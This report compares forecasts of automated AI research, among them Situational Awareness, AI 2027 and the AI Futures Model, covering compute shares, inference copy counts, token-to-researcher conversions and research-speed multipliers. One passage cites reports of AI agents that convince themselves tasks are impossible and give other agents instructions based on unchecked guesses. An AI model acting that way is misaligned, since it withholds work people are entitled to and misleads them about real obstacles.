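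A constant share rules out the shift of compute in *AI 2027*. If a developer raised the research share from 5% to 50% in one year, its AI researchers would multiply 250-fold instead of 25-fold. Growth would then return to 25-fold a year, since the share could at most double again. The shift is therefore a one-time jump, equal to less than nine months of growth at the 25-fold annual rate MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate. This makes little difference over the decade they forecast, but a large one in *AI 2027*, where AI takes over research within a year.

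Dean's table contains an increase of about this size. Among the chips that either run research agents or serve customers, the share running agents rises from 3% in 2024 to 32% at the end of 2027.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also count research in every field, including medicine and materials, when they write that "some significant fraction" of AI resources will automate research and development. A drug company that pays for AI scientists is doing research in their sense, but it is also a customer of the AI developer, so this report counts the chips it uses as serving compute. Their calculation therefore leaves out much of the conflict between customers and research, and their growth rate can't be read as a forecast for an AI developer's own research agents.

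"Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion" estimates that a century of progress in a decade would take about 600 times as much research effort, or 10,000 times if physical experiments and equipment slow it down. In its conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human effort. The share of compute that goes to research therefore hardly matters to the paper's conclusion, because it could fall to a thousandth of its starting value and research effort would still grow 10,000-fold.

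### How Aschenbrenner's forecasts have held up

Later events support the premise about chip supply more than any other premise behind the 100 million researchers. *Situational Awareness: A Two Year Scorecard* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum for which Claude did much of the research and drafting, rates rising investment as Aschenbrenner's most clearly vindicated claim and finds that investment has exceeded his projections. Dubach (2026), in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, found that most of the technology and infrastructure forecasts he examined had come true or were on course by May 2026. In November, Varun (2026), in *On Leopold Aschenbrenner*, quoted the New Yorker's judgement that spending on AI infrastructure now rivalled the US defence budget, as Aschenbrenner had predicted for 2027. However, these assessments mostly cover money and electricity, and give little evidence of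 how many chips a single developer controls.

Aschenbrenner's revenue forecast has held up less well, though the size of the miss depends on which companies are counted. He expected revenue to reach $100 billion a year by the middle of 2026 and to double every six months, which implies about $70 billion a year in March. The scorecard cites a generous estimate of about $60 billion a year in March, which would make him only slightly too optimistic. But his milestone was for one big technology company, and Dubach notes that Google had not reached it. The scorecard puts OpenAI at a little over $25 billion a year in spring 2026 and Anthropic at $19 to $20 billion.

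Lower revenue could leave more chips for research, because fewer paying customers need fewer chips, but it also makes the chips harder to pay for. OpenAI's revenue in spring 2026 would have covered about a tenth of the annual rent on Aschenbrenner's 30 million A100s, even though OpenAI was still serving customers. Giving customers none of the fleet becomes less realistic as a developer depends more on sales to pay for it.

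Aschenbrenner's latest forecast also bears on whether 6,000 tokens an hour should count as one researcher. In an investor letter of 24 November 2026, reported in *AI Is Now Building Itself* (Faisal, 2026), he predicts about three years of AI progress in 2027. His investment fund gives him a financial stake in this forecast. The pace is close to the slower of his 2024 scenarios, in which AI automates more than 90% of research in 2027 or 2028 and progress at least triples, but human researchers still slow the rest. An AI at that stage can produce as many tokens as a researcher without being able to do the whole job, so multiplying chips by tokens would overcount researchers.

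## How many AI researchers a share of the fleet can run

In Dean's forecast, 6% of OpenBrain's chips run 300,000 AI researchers in early 2027. In Aschenbrenner's, half the fleet runs 100 million. Aschenbrenner's number is hundreds of times larger partly because he counts human-equivalents, while Dean counts copies, each of which thinks many times faster than a person. Aschenbrenner estimates a chip's output from the price of tokens, while Dean estimates it from the hardware, mainly from how quickly a chip can read its own memory.

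### Why memory limits the number of copies

A model generates each token with a computation called a forward pass, for which the chip has to read the model's weights, or parameters, from memory into its processors. Reading the weights often takes much longer than the arithmetic. *How fast can we perform a forward pass*, by the machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, gives an example in which an A100 chip needs 330 microseconds to read half a gigabyte of weights and 1.6 microseconds to do the arithmetic, so its processors are idle more than 99% of the time. If 256 copies of the model generate their next tokens together, the chip reads the weights only once for all of them. Reading then takes 350 microseconds and arithmetic 400, and the chip produces about 200 times as many tokens in the same time.

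This sharing has a limit, because each copy also needs its own memory. The chip stores intermediate results for every token a copy has read or written, called the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them. The cache has to fit in fast memory beside the model, and the chip rereads it for each new token. Memory capacity therefore limits how many copies a chip can hold, especially on long tasks. According to *Heterogeneous Computing* (2026), a paper on hardware for AI agents, capacity can be the bottleneck even while the processors and the memory bandwidth (the rate at which a chip reads its memory) are underused.

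### 440,000 slow copies or 1,000 fast ones

Dean illustrates the choice with 1,000 chips of a kind that didn't exist when he wrote. He expects the leading company to design its own inference chip by 2027, with the computing power of 100 H100s, the bandwidth of 200, and 17.8 terabytes (TB) of memory. The model has 10 trillion parameters. To run as many copies as possible, the company loads one model onto each chip:

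1. At four bits per parameter, the model takes up 5 TB.
2. Of the remaining 12.8 TB, Dean reserves 1.8 TB for other purposes and gives 11 TB to the caches.
3. He assumes that each copy has 20,000 tokens in its cache on average, and calculates that 440 copies fit on a chip. The 1,000 chips run 440,000 copies.
4. For each round of tokens, a chip reads the model and all the caches, 16 TB in total. It can read 720 TB a second, so each copy generates 45 tokens a second.

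To run copies as fast as possible, the company spreads each model over ten chips and lets only ten copies share it. The chips then have to read only 5.3 TB in total, and each copy generates 1,350 tokens a second. The table also includes a middle setting, calculated from Dean's assumptions, in which 440 copies share each ten-chip model.

| | Most copies | Middle setting | Fastest copies |
|---|---|---|---|
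| Chips per loaded model | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Copies sharing each model | 440 | 440 | 10 |
| Total copies | 440,000 | 44,000 | 1,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 45 | 450 | 1,350 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 19.8M | 19.8M | 1.35M |

Speed is valuable when each step of a problem depends on the last. A copy would take about six hours to produce a million tokens of such reasoning in the slowest setting and 12 minutes in the fastest. But the fastest setting produces only about one fifteenth as many tokens in total. The middle column suggests that most of this loss occurs because so few copies share each reading of the weights. However, that column's figures depend on ten chips exchanging data for 440 copies without delay, an assumption Dean makes only for ten copies.

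The count of 440 copies per chip is doubtful. Dean's model has 250 layers, each 50,000 numbers wide. By the standard formula, its cache would hold 25 million numbers per token, or 250 gigabytes for 20,000 tokens at four bits per number, so only 44 copies would fit on a chip. Designers have ways to shrink caches tenfold, but Dean doesn't mention using one. Agents may also need much longer caches than the 20,000 tokens he assumes. Artificial Analysis' *AA-AgentPerf*, a hardware benchmark that replays real coding sessions, includes sessions that grow beyond 100,000 tokens. If the average were 100,000, Dean's 440 copies per chip would fall to 88.

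Aschenbrenner takes his exchange rate between copies and speed from Steinhardt, who calculates that a developer can swap k³ copies of a model for one copy that is k² times faster. The developer cuts the model's calculations into blocks that are k times smaller on each side, which spreads each loaded model over k² times as many chips, and has each loaded model serve 1/k as many copies. The fleet then runs 1/k³ as many copies. Each chip has 1/k³ as much work per token but runs at 1/k of its former efficiency, so it finishes k² times sooner. Total output therefore falls by a factor of k. Steinhardt expects this to work until delays of a microsecond or two in memory and networks become the bottleneck.

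Under this rule, Dean's thirtyfold speedup would mean a k of about 5.5, and the company would give up 164 slow copies for each fast one. At the fastest setting in Dean's example, it gives up 440 for the same speedup.

Aschenbrenner applies the rule with a k of about 5. He starts with the equivalent of 100 million human researchers, supplied by copies that think at five times human speed, and ends with a million copies at 100 times human speed. Those million copies still equal 100 million people, but under the rule, total output should fall about fivefold. In the footnote to the *From AGI to Superintelligence* chapter of Situational Awareness, he seems to have treated 100 million human-equivalents as 100 million copies. At five times human speed, 100 million human-equivalents are only 20 million copies, which the rule converts into about 160,000 copies at 125 times human speed.

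### The counts for 2027

For each quarter of 2027, Dean picks a setting between his two extremes, guessing that OpenBrain values speed and the number of copies about equally. The last row of this table shows his number of copies multiplied by their speed.

| | Q1 2027 | Q2 2027 | Q3 2027 | Q4 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent compute (H100e) | 400,000 | 600,000 | 800,000 | 1M |
| Projected inference chips | 4,000 | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
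| Model size (parameters) | 10T | 10T | 5T | 2T |
| Copies | 300,000 | 400,000 | 500,000 | 600,000 |
| Tokens per second, each copy | 230 | 290 | 360 | 430 |
| Tokens per second, all copies | 69M | 116M | 180M | 258M |

Dean doesn't explain how the company arranges its models, but a simple arrangement reproduces his first column. If the 4,000 chips hold 1,000 models, with four chips and 300 copies for each model, every copy generates 230 tokens a second.

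Total output grows 3.7-fold during the year. The agents' share stays at 6%, so the growth comes from more chips (a factor of 2.5) and higher output per chip (a factor of 1.5). Some of the 2.5 is due to rounding, since Dean's usage table implies growth from 420,000 to 900,000 H100e, a factor of 2.1.

That last factor is surprisingly small for a model that shrinks to a fifth of its size. Dean probably shrinks the weights but not the caches. When hundreds of copies share a model, most of the chips' bandwidth goes to the caches, so shrinking the weights saves little. A smaller model would normally have smaller caches too, so his estimate for late 2027 looks low. The shrinkage is plausible. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, which is nearly sevenfold in nine months, but OpenBrain's model also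 becomes far more capable in that time.

The estimate for early 2027 looks too high, because Dean checks the chips' memory but not how fast they can do the arithmetic. A model needs about two operations per parameter for each token, so generating 69 million tokens a second with 10 trillion parameters takes 1.4 × 10²¹ operations a second. That is 86% of the theoretical peak of 400,000 H100e, which is 1.6 × 10²¹ even if the chips handle four-bit numbers four times as fast as 16-bit ones. Steinhardt uses 40% as his standard for efficient use, and Epoch AI assumes 5% to 30% for OpenAI's inference. At 40%, output in the first quarter would be 32 million tokens a second, less than half of Dean's figure. By the fourth quarter the model is small enough that OpenBrain would need about a quarter of the peak.

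Both estimates also depend on the new chip, which has twice the bandwidth of an H100 for the same computing power, so 6% of the fleet would provide half as much bandwidth if it used H100s. Hardware has been moving in the direction Dean expected. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that AI chips' capacity to run agents grew almost twice as much as their computing power, which rose by a factor of 2.6. Measuring the fleet in H100e therefore understates how fast the number of agents can grow.

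### Other counts in AI 2027

In the summary of his supplement, Dean gives a higher figure of about a million copies by the end of 2027, each running at 50 times human speed, or 500 words a second. At about 1.3 tokens a word, that is about 670 million tokens a second, 2.6 times the fourth-quarter total in his table. He may mean the last days of December, after further gains in efficiency, but he doesn't say so.

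The story's numbers fit the table better. In Kokotajlo and colleagues' story, OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies of its Agent-3 model in March 2027, which together match 50,000 of the best human coders sped up thirtyfold. If each copy also thinks at 30 times human speed, they generate 80 million tokens a second, between Dean's totals for the first two quarters. In September, the company runs 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, at 50 times human speed, which comes to 200 million tokens a second, compared with 180 million in the table. In both months, the story has fewer copies than the table, but they run faster.

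How much work a fleet of copies can do depends on their speed as well as their number. *Counting AGIs*, a survey of such estimates, quotes a speaker who expected that OpenAI could run about 300,000 copies of GPT-4 at ten words a second. Dean forecasts the same number of copies for early 2027, but generating 17 times as many tokens per second.

### The two forecasts in one unit

Dean equates 500 words a second with 50 times human speed, which implies that a person thinks at ten words a second, or about 800 tokens a minute. Aschenbrenner assumes 100 tokens a minute, so the same chips run about eight times as many human-equivalents by his measure as by Dean's. Epoch AI's figure is between the two, at 380 words a minute, or about 500 tokens.

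| | Tokens per second | At 800 tokens a minute (Dean) | At 500 (Epoch AI) | At 100 (Aschenbrenner) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, Q1 2027 | 69M | 5.2M | 8.3M | 41M |
| AI 2027, Q4 2027 | 258M | 19M | 31M | 155M |
| Situational Awareness, half the fleet | 167M | 12.5M | 20M | 100M |

In Aschenbrenner's unit, human-equivalents, the *AI 2027* forecast rises from 41 million at the start of 2027 to 155 million at the end. It overtakes Aschenbrenner's forecast during the year, and the two never differ by more than a factor of about 2.5.

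This agreement is partly luck, because two large differences nearly cancel out. Aschenbrenner gives his researchers about eight times as large a share of the fleet, but Dean gets roughly ten times as many tokens from each H100e. Aschenbrenner uses OpenAI's 2024 prices, which imply 19 to 28 tokens a second per H100e and include any profit margin and all the inefficiencies of a real service. Dean's table implies 170 to 260 and assumes specialised chips that read memory at full speed without pause. If Dean's company got only Aschenbrenner's output from each chip, its 6% share would run between 4 and 17 million human-equivalents at 100 tokens a minute.

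### Estimates from real fleets

Epoch AI's estimate of 7 million digital workers at OpenAI in autumn 2025 averages over some very different answers. It starts with how many tokens the company could process:

- OpenAI's inference chips could do about 10²⁵ operations a day. GPT-5 probably needed 100 to 600 billion operations per token, which gives 10 to 100 trillion tokens a day.
- ChatGPT sent around 4 billion messages a day. At 4,000 tokens each, plus a quarter as many again for business customers who connect their software to the model, that gives about 20 trillion.

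Epoch AI settles on an estimate of 19 trillion tokens a day for OpenAI. A person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute uses 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about 80 million workers. But on software tasks from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI can complete, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens for work that takes a person an hour. By that measure, OpenAI had the equivalent of only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Epoch AI also divided the computing power of OpenAI's chips by that of a human brain, which gave about 100,000 workers.

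OpenAI's 19 trillion tokens a day in autumn 2025 come to 220 million a second, close to what OpenBrain's agents generate in AI 2027's scenario for late 2027. At Aschenbrenner's rate of 100 tokens a minute per human-equivalent, that is about 130 million human-equivalents, more than he expected would set off an intelligence explosion. But the models were mostly answering customers' questions, and their inability to do a researcher's job was a bigger obstacle than the number of tokens.

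Both forecasts are much smaller by the METR measure of 100,000 to a million tokens per hour of human work. OpenBrain's agents in early 2027 would equal 250,000 to 2.5 million people, and Aschenbrenner's 100 million would become 600,000 to 6 million. Both ranges are still far above the number of researchers at any AI company. Later models may need fewer tokens for the same work, or developers may let them use more tokens on harder work.

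Spending on actual AI research supports the same conclusion. *Model size scaling* reports that Anthropic spent about $22 per hour of work on each automated researcher studying how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. At Claude Opus 4.6's price of $25 per million output tokens, that buys at most about 900,000 generated tokens. Each copy in Dean's forecast generates about 830,000 tokens an hour in early 2027, which is a realistic speed for an agent doing research. But Aschenbrenner's method, which equates one person with 6,000 tokens an hour, would count one of Anthropic's agents as up to 150 researchers.

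Counting agents avoids having to convert tokens into an equivalent number of people. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) start from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the scarcest part of an AI chip. They convert these into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* reports that, by this method, all the chips shipped from 2025 to 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once using leading models. With DeepSeek V4 Pro, a cheaper Chinese model, the figure is 1.9 billion.

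In Dean's forecast, OpenBrain's agents use about 0.9% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2027. The same share of Li and Bye's total would be 300,000 to 1.5 million agents, a range that includes Dean's 600,000 copies. This overlap is the best independent support for his count, though it doesn't test how fast the copies run.

Li and Bye also convert their agent count into the equivalent of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. An agent can work all 168 hours of the week, while an employee works about 40, so each agent counts as roughly four people. By this measure, Dean's 600,000 copies would equal 2.5 million employees. The measure doesn't account for speed or quality.

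### What a token is worth in research

Some reported token counts consist mostly of text that models have reread. *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode* (Downing, 2026) reports that agents used 7.3 trillion tokens and people 1.4 trillion on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many models. Most of the agents' tokens came from rereading text they had already seen. Dean and Aschenbrenner avoid this problem by counting generated tokens, so anyone who checks their forecasts against a company's published token totals has to subtract the reread tokens first.

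Generated tokens aren't a consistent measure of work either. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 uses far fewer tokens to translate text than a person would, if human thinking time is converted to tokens, but many more on METR's software tasks. The number of tokens needed to match a human researcher depends on which parts of the job the agents are doing. They might write code for an experiment with few tokens, then waste millions on an idea that an experienced researcher would have dismissed at once.

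More tokens don't always help. *My picture of the present in AI* describes agents that have huge amounts of inference available and use it badly. Some convince themselves that a task is impossible. Others give other agents overly specific instructions based on guesses about things they haven't looked at. Epoch AI reports in *Our latest work* that in November 2026 it tested six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from its own work, and that none met its standard for an employee.

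Research output may not grow in proportion to the number of AI researchers, even if each one is capable. In AI 2027, Kokotajlo and colleagues already apply a fourfold discount, with 200,000 copies doing the work of only 50,000 sped-up coders. Phil Trammell of Epoch AI argued in July 2026 that even after AI automates research, progress may depend on how well millions of virtual researchers can divide their work and combine the results. If he is right, a developer might do better with a few thousand very fast copies than with hundreds of thousands of slow ones, even though its chips would generate far fewer tokens in total.

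## From agents and experiments to faster research

Suppose a research team needs a week to design an experiment, two weeks to write the code, two weeks to run it and a week to analyse the results. If AI agents write the code a hundred times as fast, the project takes about four weeks instead of six, so research goes 1.5 times as fast. If they also do the design and analysis almost instantly, it takes about two weeks. More agents can't shorten it further, because the experiment still takes two weeks to run on the chips. To go faster, the agents would have to run smaller experiments, choose better ones or waste fewer.

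The forecasters all accept this limit but estimate its size differently. Aschenbrenner relies on judgement, Kokotajlo and Lifland combine guesses with small surveys, and the AI Futures Model uses equations.

### A million times the effort for ten times the pace

Aschenbrenner treats research effort and experiment compute as complements, so more of one is worth much less without more of the other. The 100 million AI researchers he envisions would have no more chips for experiments than human researchers, and in Situational Awareness he calls this probably the most important bottleneck to an intelligence explosion. He therefore expects a millionfold increase in research effort to speed up algorithmic progress only about tenfold. He estimates that human researchers make algorithms about ten times as efficient every two years, so even a tenfold speedup would mean a 100,000-fold gain in one year.

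To defend the figure, he has to show that AI researchers could get ten times as much out of each experiment chip. His main reasons are:

- Small experiments go a long way. Researchers can test most ideas on small models and extrapolate. With the training cluster he expects, a company could train 100,000 models of GPT-4's size in a year, or tens of millions of GPT-3's size. It could also skip many of the large runs that now serve to confirm modest improvements.
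- AI researchers could make fewer mistakes. Colleagues at AI companies agreed with him that most projects could save between two thirds and nine tenths of their compute by avoiding bugs and running only the most informative experiments.
- They could have better intuition. An intern at a leading company told him that a senior researcher often rejected proposed experiments because the result was already predictable. An AI that had trained on millions of experiments might do this far better, perhaps judging a large run after its first 1%.
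- Their discoveries would make later experiments cheaper, since a more efficient model takes less compute to train and run.

The savings from avoiding mistakes could alone supply most of the tenfold gain, but the evidence for them is a few conversations. Experiments that need less compute help explain how rapid progress might continue, but explain much less about how it would start.

These reasons also depend little on having 100 million researchers. Aschenbrenner imagines 1,000 of them spending the equivalent of a month checking the code for one experiment. A company with a million AI researchers could do that for 1,000 experiments at once, and the 100 million in his forecast would soon run out of experiments to check.

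He credits the best counterargument to his friend James Bradbury. Tens of thousands of academics work on machine learning, but perhaps a thousand people inside the leading companies produce most of the algorithmic progress at the frontier. If research effort mattered so much, the academics would contribute more. Bradbury attributes the gap to the academics' lack of compute.

Aschenbrenner replies that only a few thousand academics are comparable to the companies' researchers, and that until recently most of the field didn't work on language models. He says those who did lacked the companies' accumulated knowledge, so they often worked on problems that didn't matter or compared their ideas with badly tuned models. Academics also can't think at 100 times human speed or read every paper in the field. As a counterexample, he cites a rumour that Google DeepMind had far more experiment compute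 than OpenAI, yet didn't seem to be improving its algorithms much faster.

Most of this reply makes the fair point that academia is a poor test of the question, but it leaves the question open. AI researchers inside a company would have its code and past results, so they would avoid the academics' worst handicaps, but they would still be very short of chips. In Aschenbrenner's forecast, 100 million researchers share 15 million A100s for experiments, or about one chip for every seven researchers. His case therefore depends on better thinking making up for scarce compute, and the Google DeepMind rumour is weak evidence for that.

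### How AI 2027 got its multipliers

Dean lists an AI R&D progress multiplier for each quarter of 2027: 4, 10, 50 and 2,000. The multiplier rises 500-fold during the year, while the number of copies only doubles and their total token output rises less than fourfold. He therefore doesn't seem to have calculated the multiplier from the number of copies and their speed, although he lists it directly below them.

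Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated multipliers for four milestones instead of for quarters:

| Milestone | What the AI can do | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | Does the best coder's job, faster and in many copies | 5 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | Does the best AI researcher's whole job, faster and in many copies | 25 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | Exceeds the best researcher by twice as much as the best exceeds the median | 250 |
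| Artificial superintelligence | Exceeds the best humans by a similar margin at every mental task | 2,000 |

Their simulation raises the multiplier smoothly from each milestone to the next, which explains why Dean has intermediate values of 10 and 50. He describes his figures as quarterly averages, but 2,000 looks more like an end-of-quarter value, because the story reaches superintelligence only in December.

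For the superhuman coder, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume that coding goes about 100 times as fast, then guess how much that helps the rest of research. The largest gain comes from concentrating chips on the best project. Today a team with a fifth of the company's experiment chips might go only 1.5 times as fast if it got all of them, because the extra chips would sit idle while the team wrote code. With almost instant coding, it could go about five times as fast. They expect this change to speed up research by a factor of 1.5 to 3. They add a factor of 1.2 to 2 for smaller experiments, another 1.2 to 2 for less waste, and 1.1 to 1.5 for experiments that test more things at once. They then reduce the result by up to a fifth because copies of one AI share blind spots. Their combined estimate is that research goes 5.8 times as fast, with a 90% range of 3.4 to 10, and they settle on 5.

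The same method gave 417 for the superhuman AI researcher, and they rejected that result because it felt too high. They then tried building up the answer from surveys:

1. Every researcher works 30 times as fast, but has a thirtieth as much compute per hour of thinking. Six AI safety researchers had estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and the median answer was 60% of their normal speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lower this to 40%, because research at the frontier needs more compute, and extrapolate to 22% for a thirtieth. Research therefore goes about 7 times as fast.
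2. The company has 30 times as many researchers, which they guess is worth a factor of 3.
3. All of them are as good as the best. Eight current and former researchers and engineers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind were asked to compare a company of its best people with a company of median ones, and their median answer was that research would go 6.25 times as fast. A real company is somewhere between the two, so Kokotajlo and Lifland use the square root, 2.5.
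4. The copies lack diversity, which roughly halves the total.

The result is 26, with a 90% range of 8 to 139. Because of a small arithmetic error, the first step uses 22% when the formula gives 26%, but correcting this would raise the result only to about 29.

Another survey asked five current or former employees of leading AI companies about a similar situation, in which everyone had 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed. On average, they expected AI progress to go about five times as fast. Kokotajlo and Lifland double that figure because about half of AI progress comes from added compute, which the copies wouldn't accelerate. They then multiply by the same 2.5 for quality, which gives 24, so they choose 25.

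The agreement is encouraging, though any error in the shared factor of 2.5 would affect both estimates equally. The five employees' answers also give reason for caution about the method behind the superhuman coder's multiplier. Their separate estimates of the gains multiplied to about 14, nearly three times their direct answer. Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the absurdly high result of 417 suggests 5 may be too high as well.

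The last two multipliers have less support. The eight researchers attributed a factor of about 3.25 to research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best human, so Kokotajlo and Lifland multiply 25 by roughly 3.25 squared and get 250. By the same reasoning, superintelligence would add a factor of 18, which they reduce to 8 to account for diminishing returns.

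A multiplier of 2,000 requires enormous gains from each experiment. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, a critique of *AI 2027*, shows what could produce a similar, 2,500-fold speedup. The AI would have to choose experiments that are 10 times better, learn 5 times as much from each, avoid bugs that would have ruined half of them, and use 1/25 as much compute per experiment. According to the critique, any one of these gains would be remarkable.

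Kokotajlo and Lifland reply to the related objection that any step AI can't accelerate will limit the whole process. They argue that choosing better experiments avoids this limit. If researchers learn twice as much from each experiment, progress doubles even when experiments take as long as before. This is true, but the disagreement then becomes how much better than the best human an AI could be at choosing experiments.

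### What the compute budget contributes

The compute budget affects these multipliers mainly through the definition of a superhuman coder, which specifies how many agents 5% of the company's compute must be able to run. Kokotajlo and Lifland say in a footnote that they took the 5% from Dean's row for agents because it is roughly the share they expect companies to use when they reach the milestone. The 200,000 copies that this share would run count as 50,000 sped-up researchers. That is 30 times the number of human researchers they project for OpenBrain, which implies a human research staff of about 1,700.

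The multipliers estimate what an AI that meets the definition could do, so neither 200,000 nor 5% appears in the calculation. The number of agents affects the multipliers only through the factor of 3, which is the gain from having 30 times as many researchers. If that gain follows a smooth curve, halving the number of agents would lower the superhuman AI researcher's multiplier from 25 to about 20.

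Experiment compute contributes even less. It grows more than fivefold during 2027 in Dean's table, but the takeoff forecast keeps it constant at the level the company had when it trained the superhuman coder. Kokotajlo and Lifland list increases in experiment compute among what they didn't have time to model. OpenBrain's decision to give experiments 35% of its chips therefore doesn't affect research speed in their calculation. Including the growth in experiment compute would probably make research faster.

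Overall AI progress also speeds up by less than the multiplier. In June 2027 of the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its AI on 6% of its compute and uses 25% for experiments, with a multiplier of 10. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for half of normal progress. The other half comes from more compute and continues at its usual pace, so overall progress is only about five times as fast.

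### The equations of the AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Model calculates the speed of research at each moment, starting with coding. It divides coding into many tasks. The labour on each task i is:

Gᵢ = Hᵢ + ηᵢ × Aᵢ

Hᵢ is the human labour on the task, Aᵢ is the agent compute, and ηᵢ is how much human labour a unit of agent compute can replace. ηᵢ stays at zero until the AI is capable enough to do the task, then rises as the AI improves. The model distributes people and agents among the tasks in the most productive way. Total coding labour, L, is then:

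L = (average of Gᵢ^ρ over all tasks)^(1/ρ), with ρ = −2

The negative exponent makes neglected tasks a bottleneck. Suppose coding consists of two equal tasks, with one unit of human labour on each. If agents provide 100 units on one task, L rises only from 1 to 1.4. If all the humans then move to the other task, L rises to 2.8.

Next comes a discount for parallel work, because a hundred coders can't finish a project a hundred times as fast as one:

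Effective coding labour = L^λ, with λ = 0.5

A hundred times as much coding labour is therefore worth as much as making the original coders ten times as fast.

Coding labour then combines with experiment compute, C, to determine how much experimental work the company gets done. The model calls this experiment throughput, X:

X = [α × (C^ζ)^r + (1 − α) × (L^λ)^r]^(1/r), with ζ = 0.65 and r = −0.155

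The exponent ζ gives experiment compute diminishing returns, so ten times as many chips count as about 4.5 times as many. α is the weight on experiment compute. Economists call this formula a constant elasticity of substitution function, and r determines how easily one input can replace the other. If r were 1, coders could fully replace chips. If r were 0, every doubling of coding labour would raise throughput by the same percentage, without limit. When r is below 0, throughput has a ceiling, however much coding labour is added. The median estimate of −0.155 is only slightly below 0, so throughput approaches its ceiling very slowly as coding labour grows.

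Research effort, R, is throughput multiplied by research taste, T:

R = T × X

The last two equations turn research effort into better AI. S is software efficiency, which measures how much capability the company gets from a given amount of training compute:

Growth rate of S = R / S^β

Effective compute = S × training compute

β measures how much harder progress becomes as researchers use up the easier ideas. With a β of 1, each doubling of software efficiency halves the growth that the same research effort can produce. Effective compute is the model's measure of AI capability. When it rises, agents can do more coding tasks and have better taste, which speeds up the next round of research.

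A rough calculation by Aschenbrenner fits the equation for S. He estimates that algorithms became 100 times as efficient in four years while a leading company's research effort grew perhaps tenfold, which implies a β of about 0.5. But he counts only people as research effort, while the model also includes experiment compute. Because that compute was growing in the same years, the model would need a higher β to explain the same history.

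The model's user sets the percentages of compute for training, experiments and coding agents. These stay fixed during a simulation, so a larger fleet of chips increases all three in proportion. In Dean's table, OpenBrain gives experiments a growing share of its chips as experiments become the bottleneck, but the simulated company can't change its percentages. The equations also have no term for customers, so the user can only represent a shift away from serving them by changing the compute the company starts with.

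### Why another agent adds so little

The formula for throughput is easier to understand with numbers. The model's developers estimated how fast research could go with unlimited coding labour but no extra experiment compute, and their 90% interval runs from 2 to 201 times the starting speed. A ceiling of 20 is near the middle of that range on a logarithmic scale, and it implies an α of 0.63. This table uses that value, with experiment compute and taste held constant:

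| Coding labour | After the discount for parallel work | Research speed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 3.2 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 3.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 6.1 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 20 |

With the same settings, cutting experiment compute to a tenth would slow research to 38% of its former speed, close to the 40% that Kokotajlo and Lifland assumed.

At the start, the coding term inside the brackets is 0.37 and the experiment term is 0.63. Because r is negative, adding labour shrinks the coding term, and a smaller total means higher throughput. With 10,000 times as much labour, the coding term falls to 0.18, and additional agents can only shrink it further. From there, doubling labour would speed up research by only 8%, while doubling experiment compute would speed it up by 41%.

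The equations give results similar to those of the earlier forecasts. Kokotajlo and Lifland expect a 100-fold speedup in coding to speed up research fivefold, and the table gives 3.9. Aschenbrenner expects a tenfold speedup from a million times the effort, and the table gives 6.1 before any improvement in taste. But the ceiling is so uncertain that this agreement doesn't mean much. If r stays the same, a millionfold increase in coding labour would speed up research 1.6 times with a ceiling of 2, and 19 times with a ceiling of 201. The AI Futures Project also acknowledges that only some of the model's parameters have empirical support and the rest are intuitive guesses.

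Another weakness is that the formula assumes the kind of research stays the same. A company with almost unlimited labour and scarce chips would probably choose projects that need more thinking and fewer experiments. Lifland notes that the model leaves this out, which is one reason he expects faster progress after coding is automated than the model predicts. Aschenbrenner gives Bradbury a similar answer, that AI researchers would develop a style of research suited to their strengths.

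### Taste comes from the model, not from the number of copies

An early simulation by Lifland, described in *Pseudocode for the model*, represents taste by how a team chooses experiments. There is a pool of 10,000 possible experiments, each with its own efficiency gain and its own times for design, coding, running and analysis. A team with a taste of 5 looks at five random experiments and chooses the one with the largest gain for the working time it needs, while a team with a taste of 1 takes whichever experiment it draws. Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the approach was promising but didn't have time to develop it.

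In the AI Futures Model, taste is a single number that multiplies throughput. The median human researcher has a taste of 1, and the original version of the model gave the top one in a thousand a taste of 3.7. An AI's taste depends on its effective compute. As the AI improves, it replaces every researcher with worse taste, and the company's taste is the average after those replacements.

This average rises slowly at first. With the original numbers, an AI with the taste of a median researcher would raise it by only about 12%, because the better half of the staff would keep choosing their own experiments. An AI with the taste of the best researcher in a thousand would raise it 3.4-fold. According to the table above, a company would need more than a thousand times as much coding labour to get the same speedup.

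This calculation doesn't include the number of copies, so a million copies have the same taste as one. That is a strong assumption, because a thousand copies could each propose an experiment and debate which was best, and their choice might well be better than a single copy's. Kokotajlo and Lifland's rejected estimate for the superhuman AI researcher included a factor of 2 to 8 for better taste through quantity. If this effect exists, agent compute is worth more than the equations imply.

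Taste can also make progress accelerate without more chips. Suppose each doubling of effective compute raises taste by m doublings, and each doubling of software efficiency makes further progress harder by β doublings. If m is greater than β, taste improves faster than the work gets harder, and each doubling takes less time than the one before. The developers call this a taste-only singularity. With Lifland's original settings, it occurred in 38% of simulations. More coding agents can bring the company to that point sooner, but they don't change whether m is greater than β.

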